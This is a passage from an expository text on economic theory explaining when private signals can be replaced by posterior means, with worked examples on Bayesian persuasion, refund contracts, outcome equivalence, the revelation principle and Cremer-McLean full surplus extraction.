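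The places where the two integrals are equal also restrict the signal. Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, explains that in one dimension the inequalities divide the range into intervals where a signal can pool values and points where it reveals them. The buyer's integrals differ between 0 and 100 and are equal from 100 upwards, so every signal that leads to this reduced model must reveal the value 200, although it can pool 0, 50 and 100 in various ways.

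Every signal passes the test. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function φ of an average is at most the average of φ, so φ(m_i) ≤ E[φ(theta_i) | s_i]. Averaging over signals gives E[φ(m_i)] ≤ E[φ(theta_i)]. Taking φ to be the shortfall max(x − t, 0), which is convex in t, gives the integral inequality. Equality at the top follows because m_i and theta_i have the same mean.

A reduced model can have the right mean and a smaller variance than the prior and still fail the test. Suppose the buyer has type 0 with probability 3/10 and type 125 with probability 7/10. The mean is 87.5, the same as the prior's, and the variance is about 3,281, well below the prior's. But a posterior mean of 0 requires certainty that the value is 0, which can happen with probability at most 1/4. The model fails the test at x = 50, where the proposed distribution has an integral of 15 and the prior has one of 12.5.

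The converse, that every distribution that passes the test comes from some signal, is harder to prove. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2025), in *Constructive Blackwell's Theorem*, show how to construct the signal when no single value has positive probability under the prior. The signal is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and h(theta_i), where h is a non-decreasing function that they compute from the prior and the desired distribution. A high signal rules out low values of theta_i, because h(theta_i) is smaller than the signal for those values.

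In one of their examples, theta_i is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target is a posterior mean of 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. They set h to 1/4 for values up to 1/3 and to 1 for higher values. A signal above 1/4 has probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and can come only from values above 1/3, which average 2/3. A signal below 1/4 comes from all the values up to 1/3 and from a quarter of the higher ones. The first group has probability 1/3 and average 1/6, and the second has probability 1/6 and average 2/3, so the overall average is 1/3, as required.

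Economists credit the theorem to several people. According to *A Short Proof of Strassen's Theorem Using Convex Analysis* (2016), Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya first proved it in 1929, for random numbers with finitely many values. David Blackwell published a version in 1951 in his work on comparing experiments, and Volker Strassen proved a more general theorem in 1965. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz brought the theorem into economics in the 1970s.

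Strassen's theorem starts from two distributions and guarantees that some pair of random variables has them, with one variable equal to the conditional mean of the other. Sinander (2026) argues in *Not Strassen's theorem* that economic models pose a different problem, because theta_i already exists and the question is whether some signal about that particular theta_i gives a posterior mean with the required distribution. Sinander proves that such a signal exists, provided the model also contains a source of randomness independent of theta_i.

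That proviso matters even in simple cases. Suppose theta_i is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the target is a posterior mean of 1/4 or 3/4. A survey that is right three times in four achieves this, but something other than theta_i has to determine when the survey is wrong. Without independent randomness, a signal could only reveal theta_i completely or not at all. Models usually assume this randomness without mentioning it, so Sinander's point has more bearing on who deserves credit than on which distributions are possible.

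### Choosing what someone else learns

The result is especially useful in models of *Bayesian persuasion*, where a sender decides in advance what a receiver will learn about theta and the receiver then acts. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the general model in 2011. Their sender chooses among distributions of posterior beliefs, and when theta can take any value in an interval, each of those beliefs is an infinite-dimensional object. If only the mean matters, the sender can instead choose a distribution of single numbers. Kolotilin writes the problem as choosing H to maximise

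∫ V(m) dH(m), subject to H being a mean-preserving contraction of the prior,

where V(m) is the sender's expected payoff when the receiver's posterior mean is m.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, represent each distribution by the integral used in the test above, which is a convex function of x. Giving no information produces the lowest curve, and giving full information produces the highest. Every convex curve between the two corresponds to some signal, so a sender can compare policies by comparing their curves.

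Kolotilin and colleagues interpret the curves economically. A buyer with posterior mean m who faces a price r has a surplus of max(m − r, 0). At a price of 60, the buyer in the example expects a surplus of 27.5 with no information, 35 with signals A, B and C, and 45 with full information. Passing the integral test is equivalent to having an expected surplus between the no-information and full-information values at every price. Kolotilin and colleagues use this to show that a sender facing a receiver with two actions gains nothing by first asking for the receiver's private type and tailoring the information to the answer.

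Suppose the price is fixed at 100 and the seller wants to maximise the probability of a sale to a buyer who knows only the prior. Without further information the buyer does not buy, because the mean is 87.5. With full information the buyer buys half the time, when the value is 100 or 200. The seller does better by recommending the object whenever it is worth 50, 100 or 200, and half the time when it is worth 0. The seller makes this recommendation with probability 7/8, and it raises the buyer's posterior mean to 87.5/(7/8) = 100, which is just enough for a sale if the buyer buys when indifferent.

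No other signal does better, which can be checked using market prices. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) treats the sender, here the seller, as a consumer who buys posterior beliefs at market prices and has the prior as an endowment. Let the price of a posterior mean m be m/100. The endowment is then worth 87.5/100 = 7/8. A posterior mean of 100 or more produces a certain sale and costs at least 1, while a lower one produces no sale, so the seller cannot afford a sale probability above 7/8.

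The price function in this example is a straight line, but in general it can be any suitable convex function. Mean-preserving contractions never raise the average of a convex function, so no feasible distribution of posterior means has a higher average price than the endowment. *The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) extends the approach to objectives that depend on several moments of the receiver's beliefs.

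If V is convex, full revelation is optimal because averaging values can only lower the sender's payoff, while if V is concave, revealing nothing is optimal. Kolotilin also finds conditions under which the best policy is to reveal moderate values and pool those at each extreme.

The same reduction works when information is for sale. In *Persuaded Search* (2023), a principal offers an agent a signal about a good's quality, and the agent cares only about expected quality. Although a contract could specify any signal, the model describes it by a price and a distribution of posterior means.

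### Risk aversion and refunds

All of these applications need affine payoffs, and risk aversion is the simplest way to violate that condition. Suppose the buyer counts each unit of loss twice and each unit of gain once, and the price is 40. After signal B, the buyer gains 10 for certain. After signal A, the buyer either gains 60 or loses 40, and the loss counts as 80, so buying is worth (60 − 80)/2 = −10. A buyer with signal A therefore refuses. The reduced model combines the two signals into a type that gains 10, so it predicts that everyone will buy, but only half do.

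For a single price, the modeller could solve this problem by redefining theta_i as the buyer's utility from the purchase. But the point at which gains turn into losses changes with the price, so a seller comparing several prices would need a different definition of theta_i, and a different posterior mean, for each one.

Refunds violate the condition even for a risk-neutral buyer. Suppose the buyer can pay 60, take the object home, find out its value and return it for a full refund. The buyer keeps it only if it is worth more than 60, so the contract is worth

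E[max(theta_i, 60) | s_i] − 60.

After signal A, the buyer has a 1/2 chance of keeping an object worth 100, so the contract is worth 20. After signal B, the buyer always returns the object, so the contract is worth nothing. Type 50 in the reduced model also gets nothing. Without the refund, buying would be worth −10 after either signal, and combining the two signals would do no harm.

Averaged over all signals, the contract is worth 45 in the original model and 35 in the reduced one. The difference of 10 equals the difference between the expected shortfalls below 60 (17.5 and 7.5), because max(theta_i, 60) equals theta_i plus its shortfall below 60. The integrals used to check whether a reduced model is feasible therefore also measure how much the reduced model understates the value of a refund.

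The buyer's payoff is affine in theta_i whether he keeps the object or returns it. The refund is a problem because he chooses between the two after learning more about theta_i. In the reduced model he learns nothing more, so being able to delay the choice has no value.

*Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 1998) studies sellers who profit from this option. Their customers know only the distribution of their value theta_i when they sign a contract, and learn the value later. A refund contract is worth the expected value of the larger of theta_i and the refund, minus the advance payment. The larger of the two is convex in theta_i, so any refund contract is worth at least as much to a customer whose distribution is a mean-preserving spread of another customer's. Signals A and B are an example, since theta_i has the same mean after both but is more uncertain after A.

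The paper illustrates the point with airline tickets. Half the potential buyers are leisure travellers who value a trip at 600 for certain. The other half are business travellers, whose trip is worth 1,000 or nothing with equal probability. The airline offers a non-refundable ticket for 600 and a fully refundable one for 1,000. Business travellers would expect to lose 100 on the non-refundable ticket, so they choose the refundable one and return it if they don't need to travel. If carrying a passenger costs almost nothing, the airline earns 600 from half of its potential buyers and 1,000 from a quarter of them, an average of 550 per potential buyer.

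The reduced model has two types, 500 and 600, who know their values exactly. An airline maximizes its revenue from them by charging everyone 500, so the model understates the airline's maximum revenue by 50 per potential buyer. The model also puts the customers in the wrong order for pricing, since the business travellers, who pay the higher price, have the lower posterior mean.

In Courty and Li's 2000 version, the seller may subsidise customers who face less uncertainty by giving them a low refund. A refund below the cost of carrying a passenger leads some leisure travellers to fly when their trip is worth less than that cost. But it makes the leisure ticket less attractive to business travellers, who care more about the refund, so the airline can charge them more for the flexible ticket.

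*Robust Pricing with Refunds* (2018) considers a seller who wants to maximize worst-case profit. Refunds let the seller discriminate between buyers with different posterior beliefs, and the best refund policy guarantees strictly more profit than any random choice of prices. A model that replaced each belief with its mean would not capture this advantage when the means were equal.

The reduction is still valid if the seller doesn't offer refunds. *Screening Frontiers* (2026), which restates Courty and Li's problem, notes that sellers commonly charge a posted price with no refund even though consumers are unsure of their values. A buyer who accepts such an offer gets theta_i minus the price whatever happens later. This payoff is affine in theta_i, so the buyer needs to know only the posterior mean. Whether the reduction is valid may therefore depend on which contracts the seller can offer.

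When the mean is not enough, the modeller can add more numbers to the type. For the refund contract at 60, the type needs only the expected values of theta_i and max(theta_i, 60). Signal A then becomes the type (50, 80) and signal B the type (50, 60), so the model no longer merges them. If the seller can offer many different refunds, the type must include more of these expected values, and in the limit it becomes the buyer's whole posterior distribution.

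The analysis is harder when the type is a vector of posterior means. A distribution of these vectors is still possible exactly when every convex function has an average under it no higher than under the prior, but Wang notes that the integral test has no direct counterpart in several dimensions. Accordingly, most progress in persuasion theory has come from models with linear utilities, as *Persuasion and Matching* (2025) observes.

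## Why the original and the reduced model have the same outcomes

Buyers with signals A and B have the same best replies, but they may choose different actions when two are equally good. The reduced model represents both with one type, so in the proof that type can randomise.

### What has to match

Every Bayesian Nash equilibrium generates a joint distribution of the players' actions and posterior means, which shows, for example, how often a buyer with posterior mean 50 buys. The original and reduced models are *outcome-equivalent* if their equilibria generate the same set of these distributions.

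If these distributions match, so do expected payoffs. With m_i substituted for theta_i as before, player i's average payoff is

E[f_i(a) + g_i(a) × m_i],

which the joint distribution of a and m_i determines completely.

Outcomes can be defined in other ways. *Garbling of signals and outcome equivalence* also counts two information structures as equivalent when they induce the same equilibrium outcomes, and characterises such pairs by "garblings", which transform one structure's signals into the other's. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) defines an outcome as a joint distribution of actions and states, where the state is the unknown quantity. Under that definition, the reduction would not preserve outcomes, because it changes the distribution of theta_i. In the buyer example, the values 0 and 100 never occur in the reduced model.

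### From the reduced model to the original

Suppose player i considers the action a_i. Let F_i(a_i) and G_i(a_i) be the averages of f_i and g_i over the other players' actions. The expected payoff is then

F_i(a_i) + G_i(a_i) × m_i.

Since signals are independent across players, another player's strategy affects the two averages only through how often that player takes each action overall. It makes no difference to player i which signals led to which actions.

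Take any equilibrium of the reduced model, and let τ_i(a_i | m) be the probability that type m of player i takes action a_i. In the original model, let player i, after a signal s_i with posterior mean m_i, take action a_i with probability τ_i(a_i | m_i). A type's probability is the total probability of its signals, so each player takes each action with the same probability in both models. F_i and G_i are therefore also the same, and an action that is a best reply for type m is a best reply for every signal with posterior mean m. The new strategies thus form an equilibrium of the original model, with the same joint distribution of actions and posterior means.

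*Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) uses a similar step in a different game. It groups a player's signals into equivalence classes and shows that any equilibrium of the simpler game, in which the player observes only the class, is also an equilibrium of the original. The simpler game's equilibrium payoffs are therefore a subset of the original's. This is enough to show that players can reach a certain payoff, but ruling out a payoff also requires the other half of the proof, which shows that the original has no further equilibrium payoffs.

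### From the original model to the reduced one

Take any equilibrium of the original model, in which signal s_i leads to action a_i with probability σ_i(a_i | s_i). In the reduced model, let type m play the average of what the signals with posterior mean m played, weighted by their probabilities:

τ_i(a_i | m) = Σ P(s_i) × σ_i(a_i | s_i) / P(m),

where the sum runs over the signals with mean m and P(m) is their total probability.

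Multiplying both sides by P(m) shows that type m contributes the same total probability to each action as its signals do together. The other players therefore face the same distribution of actions in both models, so F_i and G_i do not change.

We must also show that every action type m uses is a best reply. If τ_i(a_i | m) is positive, at least one signal with mean m led player i to play a_i in the original equilibrium, so a_i maximised F_i + G_i × m. Type m faces the same F_i and G_i, so a_i is a best reply for it too. Mixing best replies gives the same payoff as playing any one of them, so the averaged strategies form an equilibrium.

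For each player i, the probability of having mean m and taking action a_i is P(m) × τ_i(a_i | m) in both models. Signals and private randomisation are independent across players, so the joint distribution of means and actions is the product of these probabilities. It is therefore the same in both models, which makes them outcome-equivalent.

The argument also works with infinitely many signals. With a continuum of signals, τ_i(· | m) is the conditional distribution of player i's action given the posterior mean m, and the best-reply condition holds for almost every m. *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* describes a strategy by a joint distribution of types and actions instead of a rule that assigns an action to each type. In that description, averaging replaces each signal with its posterior mean and keeps the action.

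### The buyer at a price of 50

Suppose the buyer from the earlier example faces a price of 50. The buyer buys after signal C, which has a posterior mean of 200. Signals A and B both have a posterior mean of 50, so the buyer is indifferent after either one, and in one equilibrium buys after A but not after B. Signal A has probability 1/2, and A and B together have probability 3/4, so in the averaged strategy type 50 buys with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

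| | Original model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of a sale** | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 = 3/4 |
| **Seller's expected revenue** | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| **Buyer's expected payoff** | 1/4 × 150 = 37.5 | 1/4 × 150 = 37.5 |

Only the overall frequency of the buyer's orders matters to other players. Suppose a courier decides whether to be on call. Being on call costs the courier 7, each delivery earns 10, and the buyer pays and receives the object only if the courier is on call. If orders arrive three times in four, the courier expects to earn 10 × 3/4 − 7 = 0.5 and chooses to be on call. This holds whether the orders come from all the buyers with signal A or from two thirds of the buyers with type 50. Both models also have an equilibrium in which the buyer never orders and the courier is never on call.

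Several equilibria of the original model can correspond to the same equilibrium of the reduced model, because outcome equivalence matches outcomes rather than individual strategies. If buyers with signal B always bought and those with signal A bought half the time, the probability that a buyer is indifferent and buys would again be 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and type 50 would again buy with probability 2/3.

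For the two models to have the same outcomes, we must also allow mixed strategies. The first equilibrium needs no coin toss in the original model, because the buyer can act differently at signals A and B. *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action Sets* (2021) makes the same observation about pure strategies in general, which still produce random actions because they respond to random signals. The paper calls two strategies of a player *exactly equivalent* if they give everyone the same expected payoffs against every combination of the others' strategies. Playing the average at both A and B is exactly equivalent to buying only at A. But if we allowed only pure strategies, the sale probability in the reduced model could only be 1/4 or 1, whereas in the original it could also be 1/2 or 3/4.

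### What the equivalence leaves out

The joint distribution of actions and posterior means doesn't determine how often a buyer with a given value gets the object. When only buyers with signals A and C buy, a buyer who values the object at 0 always buys, so the object is sold to such a buyer with probability 1/4. If buyers with signals A and B both follow the averaged strategy instead, this probability is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. The two equilibria still have the same outcome under our definition, and in the reduced model nobody has a value of 0.

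This difference matters to a consumer agency that counts worthless purchases, which make up a third of all sales in the first equilibrium and two ninths in the second. We can't work out the correct share from the reduced model, even if we know exactly how often each type buys.

An agency that wanted to know the total value of the objects sold could, however, calculate it from the reduced model. In the original model, buyers with signal A contribute 1/2 × 50 = 25 and buyers with signal C contribute 1/4 × 200 = 50, for a total of 75. In the reduced model, type 50 also buys with total probability 1/2 and contributes 25, so the total is the same. Any observer whose payoff is affine in theta_i for each combination of actions can use the reduced model, because averaging such a payoff only requires m_i.

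Designers are often observers of this kind. In *Optimal Disclosure of Information to a Privately Informed Receiver* (2021), both the designer's payoff and the incentive constraints depend only on the distribution of posterior means and the distribution of actions given those means. In *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022), a risk-neutral buyer learns about an uncertain taste for quality before choosing from a seller's menu. The paper treats two signals as identical if they have the same distribution of posterior means, since that distribution determines the buyer's expected surplus from any menu.

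The equivalence also covers only average payoffs. In the original model, a buyer with signal A who pays 50 either gains 50 or loses 50, while type 50 in the reduced model breaks even for certain. A lender worried about whether the buyer can absorb a loss would need the original model, although the difference doesn't affect the buyer's own decision.

### Direct mechanisms that ask for posterior means

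We can now combine the equivalence with the revelation principle. A mechanism defines a game whose actions are messages, so if each player's payoff from every outcome is affine in theta_i, the averaging argument applies to any equilibrium in which players choose messages based on their signals. It gives an equilibrium of the same mechanism in the reduced model, where type m of player i draws a message from τ_i(· | m).

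The revelation principle then gives a direct mechanism in which each player reports a posterior mean and the mechanism sends messages according to τ_i on the player's behalf. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium in the reduced model. By the first half of the equivalence proof, it is also an equilibrium in the original model for each player to compute m_i from s_i and report it. Any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism played on signals is therefore also an equilibrium outcome of a direct mechanism in which players report only their posterior means.

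In the sale at 50, a buyer who reports 50 gets the object with probability 2/3, a buyer who reports 200 always gets it, and whoever gets it pays 50. A buyer with mean 200 expects to gain 150 by reporting honestly and 100 by reporting 50. A buyer with mean 50 expects to gain nothing from either report. A direct mechanism in which the buyer reports the signal could avoid the lottery by selling when the report is A or C, but it would produce the same outcome.

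The truthfulness condition becomes simple. If F_i(r) and G_i(r) are now the averages of f_i and g_i after a report of r when the others are honest, the condition is

F_i(m) + G_i(m) × m ≥ F_i(r) + G_i(r) × m

for every true mean m and report r. Writing the same condition for a player whose true mean is r and adding the two gives

(G_i(m) − G_i(r)) × (m − r) ≥ 0.

In a sale, G_i is buyer i's probability of getting the object, so no mechanism can give the buyer a lower probability at a higher posterior mean. The original signals may be long market reports, but the designer only has to consider rules in which this probability is a nondecreasing function of the posterior mean.

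The method extends to players with several unknown quantities. *Multi-Dimensional Screening* (Deb and Roesler, 2021) studies a seller of several goods and a buyer who is still learning what each is worth. The buyer's value for a bundle is a constant multiple of the sum of its goods' values, so it is linear in those values. Deb and Roesler can therefore, "without loss", relabel every signal with the vector of posterior means it produces. This relabelling leaves the buyer uncertain about the true values, so it is only the first part of our reduction.

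Relabelling lets Deb and Roesler search over distributions of estimates instead of over all learning processes. They find that the learning process best for the buyer leads the seller to offer all the goods together at one price, and that it gives the seller the lowest profit of any learning process.

Like other direct mechanisms, this one depends on the distribution of types, as *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) points out for first-price auctions. When types are posterior means, a new survey can change the mechanism even if the distribution of values stays the same.

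Suppose each bidder's value in the earlier two-bidder first-price auction is still uniform on [0,1], but the bidder learns only that it is one of two equally likely numbers 0.5 apart, such as 0.1 and 0.6. The posterior means are then uniform between 1/4 and 3/4. In equilibrium a bidder with mean m bids (m + 1/4)/2, so the direct mechanism has to charge the winner (r + 1/4)/2 after a report of r, instead of r/2. A winning bidder with a posterior mean of 0.5 would pay 0.375, compared with 0.25 when bidders know their values.

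### When signals with equal means lead to different treatment

In any equilibrium of any mechanism, a player has the same expected payoff after any two signals with the same posterior mean, because after either signal the player could send the message they would send after the other and get the same expected payoff. If the player sends different messages after the two signals, they must be indifferent between those messages.

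This happens less often than the buyer example might suggest. For each message, F_i + G_i × m is a straight line in m, and the player's equilibrium payoff V_i(m) is the highest of these lines at m. If two signals with mean m lead to messages with different values of G_i, two lines with different slopes cross at m, and V_i has a kink there. For the sale at 50, the lines are 0 (don't buy) and m − 50 (buy), and the kink is at 50. At a price of 49, buyers with signals A and B would all buy, and at 51 none would.

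A maximum of straight lines is convex, and a convex function of one variable has at most countably many kinks. If no single posterior mean has positive probability, the posterior mean falls on a kink with probability zero, so signals with equal means lead to the same G_i with probability one. In the buyer example the kink matters because a posterior mean of exactly 50 has probability 3/4.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2000) prove a related result for signals with several components in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*. They show that if signals are independent across agents and have continuous densities, then almost everywhere an agent's probability of getting each alternative cannot depend on a component that doesn't affect the agent's own payoff. The designer can ask about such a component but cannot make the answer matter to the agent, because the agent would then give whichever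 answer was more favourable.

Some authors assume that a player behaves the same way after any two signals that leave the player with the same decision problem. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, call an equilibrium with this property *regular*. Under our baseline conditions, restricting attention to regular equilibria excludes no outcomes, because the averaged strategies are regular and have the same outcome as the ones they replace. Whitmeyer defines a strict equilibrium as one in which every type strictly prefers its own message to any other. A strict equilibrium on signals is regular, since signals with equal means have the same unique best message.

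Regularity can prevent an efficient outcome when one player's signal affects another's payoff. Dasgupta and Maskin describe two companies bidding to drill for oil. Company 1 privately knows its drilling cost and how much oil lies in the eastern half of the tract, and company 2 knows its own cost and the amount in the western half. With oil priced at 1, company 1 has the same decision problem if it expects 100 units and has a cost of 60 as if it expects 70 and has a cost of 30. Both companies would extract the same oil, so the one with the lower cost should get the rights. If company 2's cost is 45, it should win in the first case and company 1 should win in the second, but a regular equilibrium cannot distinguish the two cases. Averaging would also hide how much oil company 1 expects, which company 2 would like to know.

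### Canonical information structures

Miyashita (2026), in *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games*, also replaces complicated signals with single numbers, but starts from the players' actions. The games have a continuum of agents, quadratic payoffs and a common unknown state theta. The state and signals are normally distributed, and each agent's best reply is linear in the agent's expectations of theta and the others' actions. Almost every such game has exactly one equilibrium in which actions are linear in signals.

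In a *canonical* information structure, agent i observes only

S*(i) = h(i) × theta + ε(i),

where h(i) measures how strongly the signal responds to the state, and the noise ε(i) may be correlated across agents. Miyashita proves that for any information structure in this class and any linear equilibrium, some canonical structure has an equilibrium with the same joint distribution of actions and the state. The two structures are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that an outsider who could see all the actions and the state would be unable to tell them apart.

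Each agent's canonical signal is their equilibrium action, shifted to have a mean of 0 and rescaled to have a variance of 1. This signal contains just enough information for the agent to choose the same action as in the original model. It resembles the mediator's recommendation in Myerson's version of the revelation principle.

In Miyashita's main example, firms choose how much to produce without knowing the strength of demand, theta. To maximize profit, each firm produces (1 − t) times its expectation of theta − Y, where t is the tax rate and Y is total output. Suppose theta has mean 0 and variance 1, and each firm sees a private signal S_1 and a public signal S_2, each equal to theta plus independent noise with variance 1. Without a tax, each firm produces S_1/4 + S_2/8 in the linear equilibrium, so the canonical signal is proportional to 2S_1 + S_2. With a tax of 50%, each firm produces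 S_1/7 + 2S_2/21, which is proportional to 3S_1 + 2S_2.

If firms had only the canonical signal from the untaxed market, they could not respond to the tax by putting relatively more weight on the public signal. The variance of total output would then be:

| | With both original signals | With the canonical signal from the untaxed market |
|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| **50% tax** | 0.066 | 0.062 |

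A tax authority that inferred the canonical structure from untaxed firms would therefore predict too little variation in output. Miyashita warns that observational equivalence can fail in this way when payoffs change, and instead uses the canonical structure to find lower bounds. For example, knowing the firms' true signals must remove at least as large a share of the variance of theta as knowing the canonical signal does. Here the canonical signal removes 9/14 (about 64%) and the true signals remove 2/3 (about 67%).

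The posterior-mean reduction uses only the joint distribution of theta_i and s_i, so the same reduced model works for every affine payoff, every mechanism and every equilibrium. A designer can change a tax or an auction rule and keep the same types.

Miyashita's result is stronger in other respects. It preserves the joint distribution of actions and the state itself, because the canonical signal remains a noisy signal of an unknown theta. It also allows signals to be correlated across agents. In the untaxed market, a firm's posterior mean of theta is (S_1 + S_2)/3, which weights the two signals equally, but its output depends twice as strongly on the private signal as on the public one. Two firms with the same posterior mean can therefore strictly prefer different outputs, because a firm that sees a high public signal expects its competitors to produce more.

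## When a signal also carries information about other players

The equivalence proof assumes that each player's signal is independent of the other players' signals. But a buyer who learns something about an object often also learns how much rivals are likely to want it. Two signals can then give the buyer the same posterior mean but different beliefs about rivals, and a designer can use that difference.

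### Side bets

In the earlier example, signal A (a value of 0 or 100) and signal B (a value of 50) both have a posterior mean of 50. Suppose the buyer now has a rival whose own value is high or low, and the designer can offer bets on which it is:

| | After signal A | After signal B |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability that the rival is high** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Bet on high: win 1 if high, lose 2 if low** | 0 | −1 |
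| **Bet on low: win 1 if low, lose 2 if high** | −1 | 0 |

For example, the bet on high is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 after signal A and 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1 after signal B. A buyer who has to take one of the bets therefore reveals the signal by which one they choose, and loses nothing on average. The designer can settle the bets by asking the rival, who has no reason to lie if the answer affects only the buyer.

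Suppose a seller wants to prevent worthless purchases and so wants to sell only after signal B. The seller sets a price of 40 and requires anyone who buys to take the bet on low at 20 times the stakes. After either signal, the buyer expects to gain 10 on the object. The buyer expects to break even on the bet after signal B but to lose 20 on it after signal A, and so buys only after signal B. With the bet on high instead, the buyer would buy only after signal A. Under independence, no mechanism could have given the buyer different expected payoffs after the two signals.

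The reduced model merges the signals into type 50, who thinks the rival is high with probability 5/9. This type expects to lose about 13 on the bet and refuses the offer. The reduced model therefore has no sale and omits an outcome available to the designer, in which the seller sells after signal B.

### Extracting the full surplus

Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) gives an example in which the seller uses a side bet to take everything that bidders could gain from an auction. Two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100, and each thinks the other has the same value with probability 2/3. The object goes to a bidder with the highest reported value, who pays that value. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a bet that costs 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and pays 15 if the other reports 10.

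A bidder with value 10 breaks even on this bet on average. A bidder with value 100 who reported 10 would expect to lose 15 on it. The lie would also give that bidder a 1/3 × 1/2 chance of getting the object for 90 less than it is worth. This expected gain of 15 cancels the expected loss on the bet, so lying brings no advantage. The seller's expected revenue is 70, the average value of the object to whoever values it most.

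Jacques Cremer and Richard McLean developed the example into a general theory in two papers. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) gave sufficient conditions for a seller to extract the full surplus, even when one buyer's valuation depends on the characteristics of others. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) characterised all the environments in which some auction earns the seller as much as she would earn if she knew every bidder's willingness to pay.

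The lecture notes *Auctions 4* give a short construction:

1. Choose an auction in which honesty is optimal whatever the others report, and compute each type's expected surplus in it.
2. Write down a matrix of bidder i's beliefs, with a row for each of i's types and a column for each combination of the others' types.
3. Find a fee that depends only on the others' reports and whose expected value, for each type of bidder i, equals that type's surplus.
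4. Charge bidder i this fee for taking part.

The fee doesn't affect what bidder i reports, because i's report cannot change it. Step 3 requires solving one linear equation for each type. A solution always exists if the rows of the matrix are linearly independent (the *rank condition*).

In Myerson's example, the seller can start from a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other bidder's report. A bidder with value 100 has an expected surplus of 1/3 × 90 = 30, and a bidder with value 10 has none. If c(10) and c(100) are the fees when the other bidder reports 10 and 100, the equations are

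2/3 × c(10) + 1/3 × c(100) = 0
1/3 × c(10) + 2/3 × c(100) = 30.

The solution is c(10) = −30 and c(100) = 60. The auction earns 40 on average and the two fees together add 30, which again makes 70. If the values were independent, the two rows would be identical, and any such fee would cost both types the same on average.

If honesty only has to be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a weaker condition is enough. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, explain this condition, *convex independence*, which requires that no type's belief is a weighted average of other types' beliefs. For each type t there is then a bet on which t breaks even and every other type loses. The seller offers a contract that charges t's surplus v(t) plus α times the bet. Another type r, which expects to lose z on the bet, avoids this contract if

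α > (v(r) − v(t))/z.

With finitely many types, the seller can always make α large enough. The condition fails if a third type thinks the rival is high with probability 1/2, halfway between 1/3 and 2/3. The value of a bet on the rival changes linearly with this probability, so if the middle type breaks even, the other two types cannot both lose. But when the other bidders have at least as many combinations of types as the bidder has types, almost all beliefs satisfy the condition. With infinitely many types, Lopomo and colleagues show that the seller may have to leave some types a small surplus.

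### Objections to full extraction

These results imply that private information is usually worth nothing to the people who have it. Cremer and McLean themselves thought this "counterfactual", as Ollár and Penta (2025) recall in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*.

One explanation is that bidders cannot afford the bets. If each bidder in Myerson's example thinks the other shares their value with probability p, the fee after a report of 100 is

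c(100) = 90p(1 − p)/(2p − 1).

This is 60 when p = 2/3 but about 1,125 when p = 0.51, for an object worth at most 100. Bidders with *limited liability*, who cannot lose more than a certain amount, could not pay it, and risk-averse bidders would want compensation for the risk. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) recounts Jacques Robert's result that full extraction fails in either case. Myerson finds that even a mild restriction, that the seller may never pay money to the bidders, lowers the highest possible revenue from 70 to 66⅔.

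Collusion is another problem. If two bidders in the second-price version agreed to report 10, each would receive 30, and one would also get the object for 10.

*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman 2004) showed that full extraction can fail even without these obstacles. Full extraction requires beliefs to determine preferences, meaning that two types with the same belief about the others never have different values. Suppose some bidders value the object at 10 but have the same beliefs as bidders who value it at 100. They would also expect to pay a fee of 30, but have no surplus to pay it from, so they would stay away. A seller who wants them to take part must lower the fee, which leaves the bidders with value 100 some surplus.

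Neeman's example is a public good that two agents can pay for jointly. Type H values it at 1 and type L at 0, and each type thinks the other agent is probably like itself. Side bets reveal the agents' beliefs and therefore their values, so a designer can charge each agent the full value. Neeman then adds a type LH, with L's value and H's belief. When both agents have H's belief, their values are independent given those beliefs, and each is tempted to claim a value of 0 and let the other pay. In a version with many agents, where the cost grows at least in proportion to their number, the probability that any voluntary, self-financing mechanism provides the good tends to zero as the number of agents grows.

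The posterior-mean reduction can merge signals safely only if each posterior mean goes with only one belief. Neeman's condition for full extraction is the converse, that each belief goes with only one value.

Theorists disagree about how common Neeman's condition is. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris pointed out that a modeller can easily break it in any model that satisfies it by replacing each type's value, with a small probability, by a random one while leaving that type's beliefs unchanged. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) concluded that full surplus extraction is generically impossible. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, concluded that it is generic in a topological sense. The answer depends on how one measures the size of a set of models, so neither result settles how often a real seller could extract the full surplus.

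The designer must also know the bidders' beliefs. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) finds that full extraction is still possible if the uncertainty about beliefs is small enough. In Ollár and Penta's model, the designer knows only a set of possible beliefs for each type. It can be enough for the designer to know how an agent's expectation of some feature of the others' types changes with the agent's own type. The designer can then implement any allocation rule, but the agents generally keep some surplus. They keep less when the designer knows more about their beliefs.

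These objections limit how much surplus a designer can extract, but they don't make it safe to merge signals A and B, because much smaller bets can still change who gets the object. At a price of 49.50, a bet with the original stakes of 1 and 2 is enough to separate the two signals, so the buyer never has to risk more than 2 on the bet.

### Information that matters to someone else

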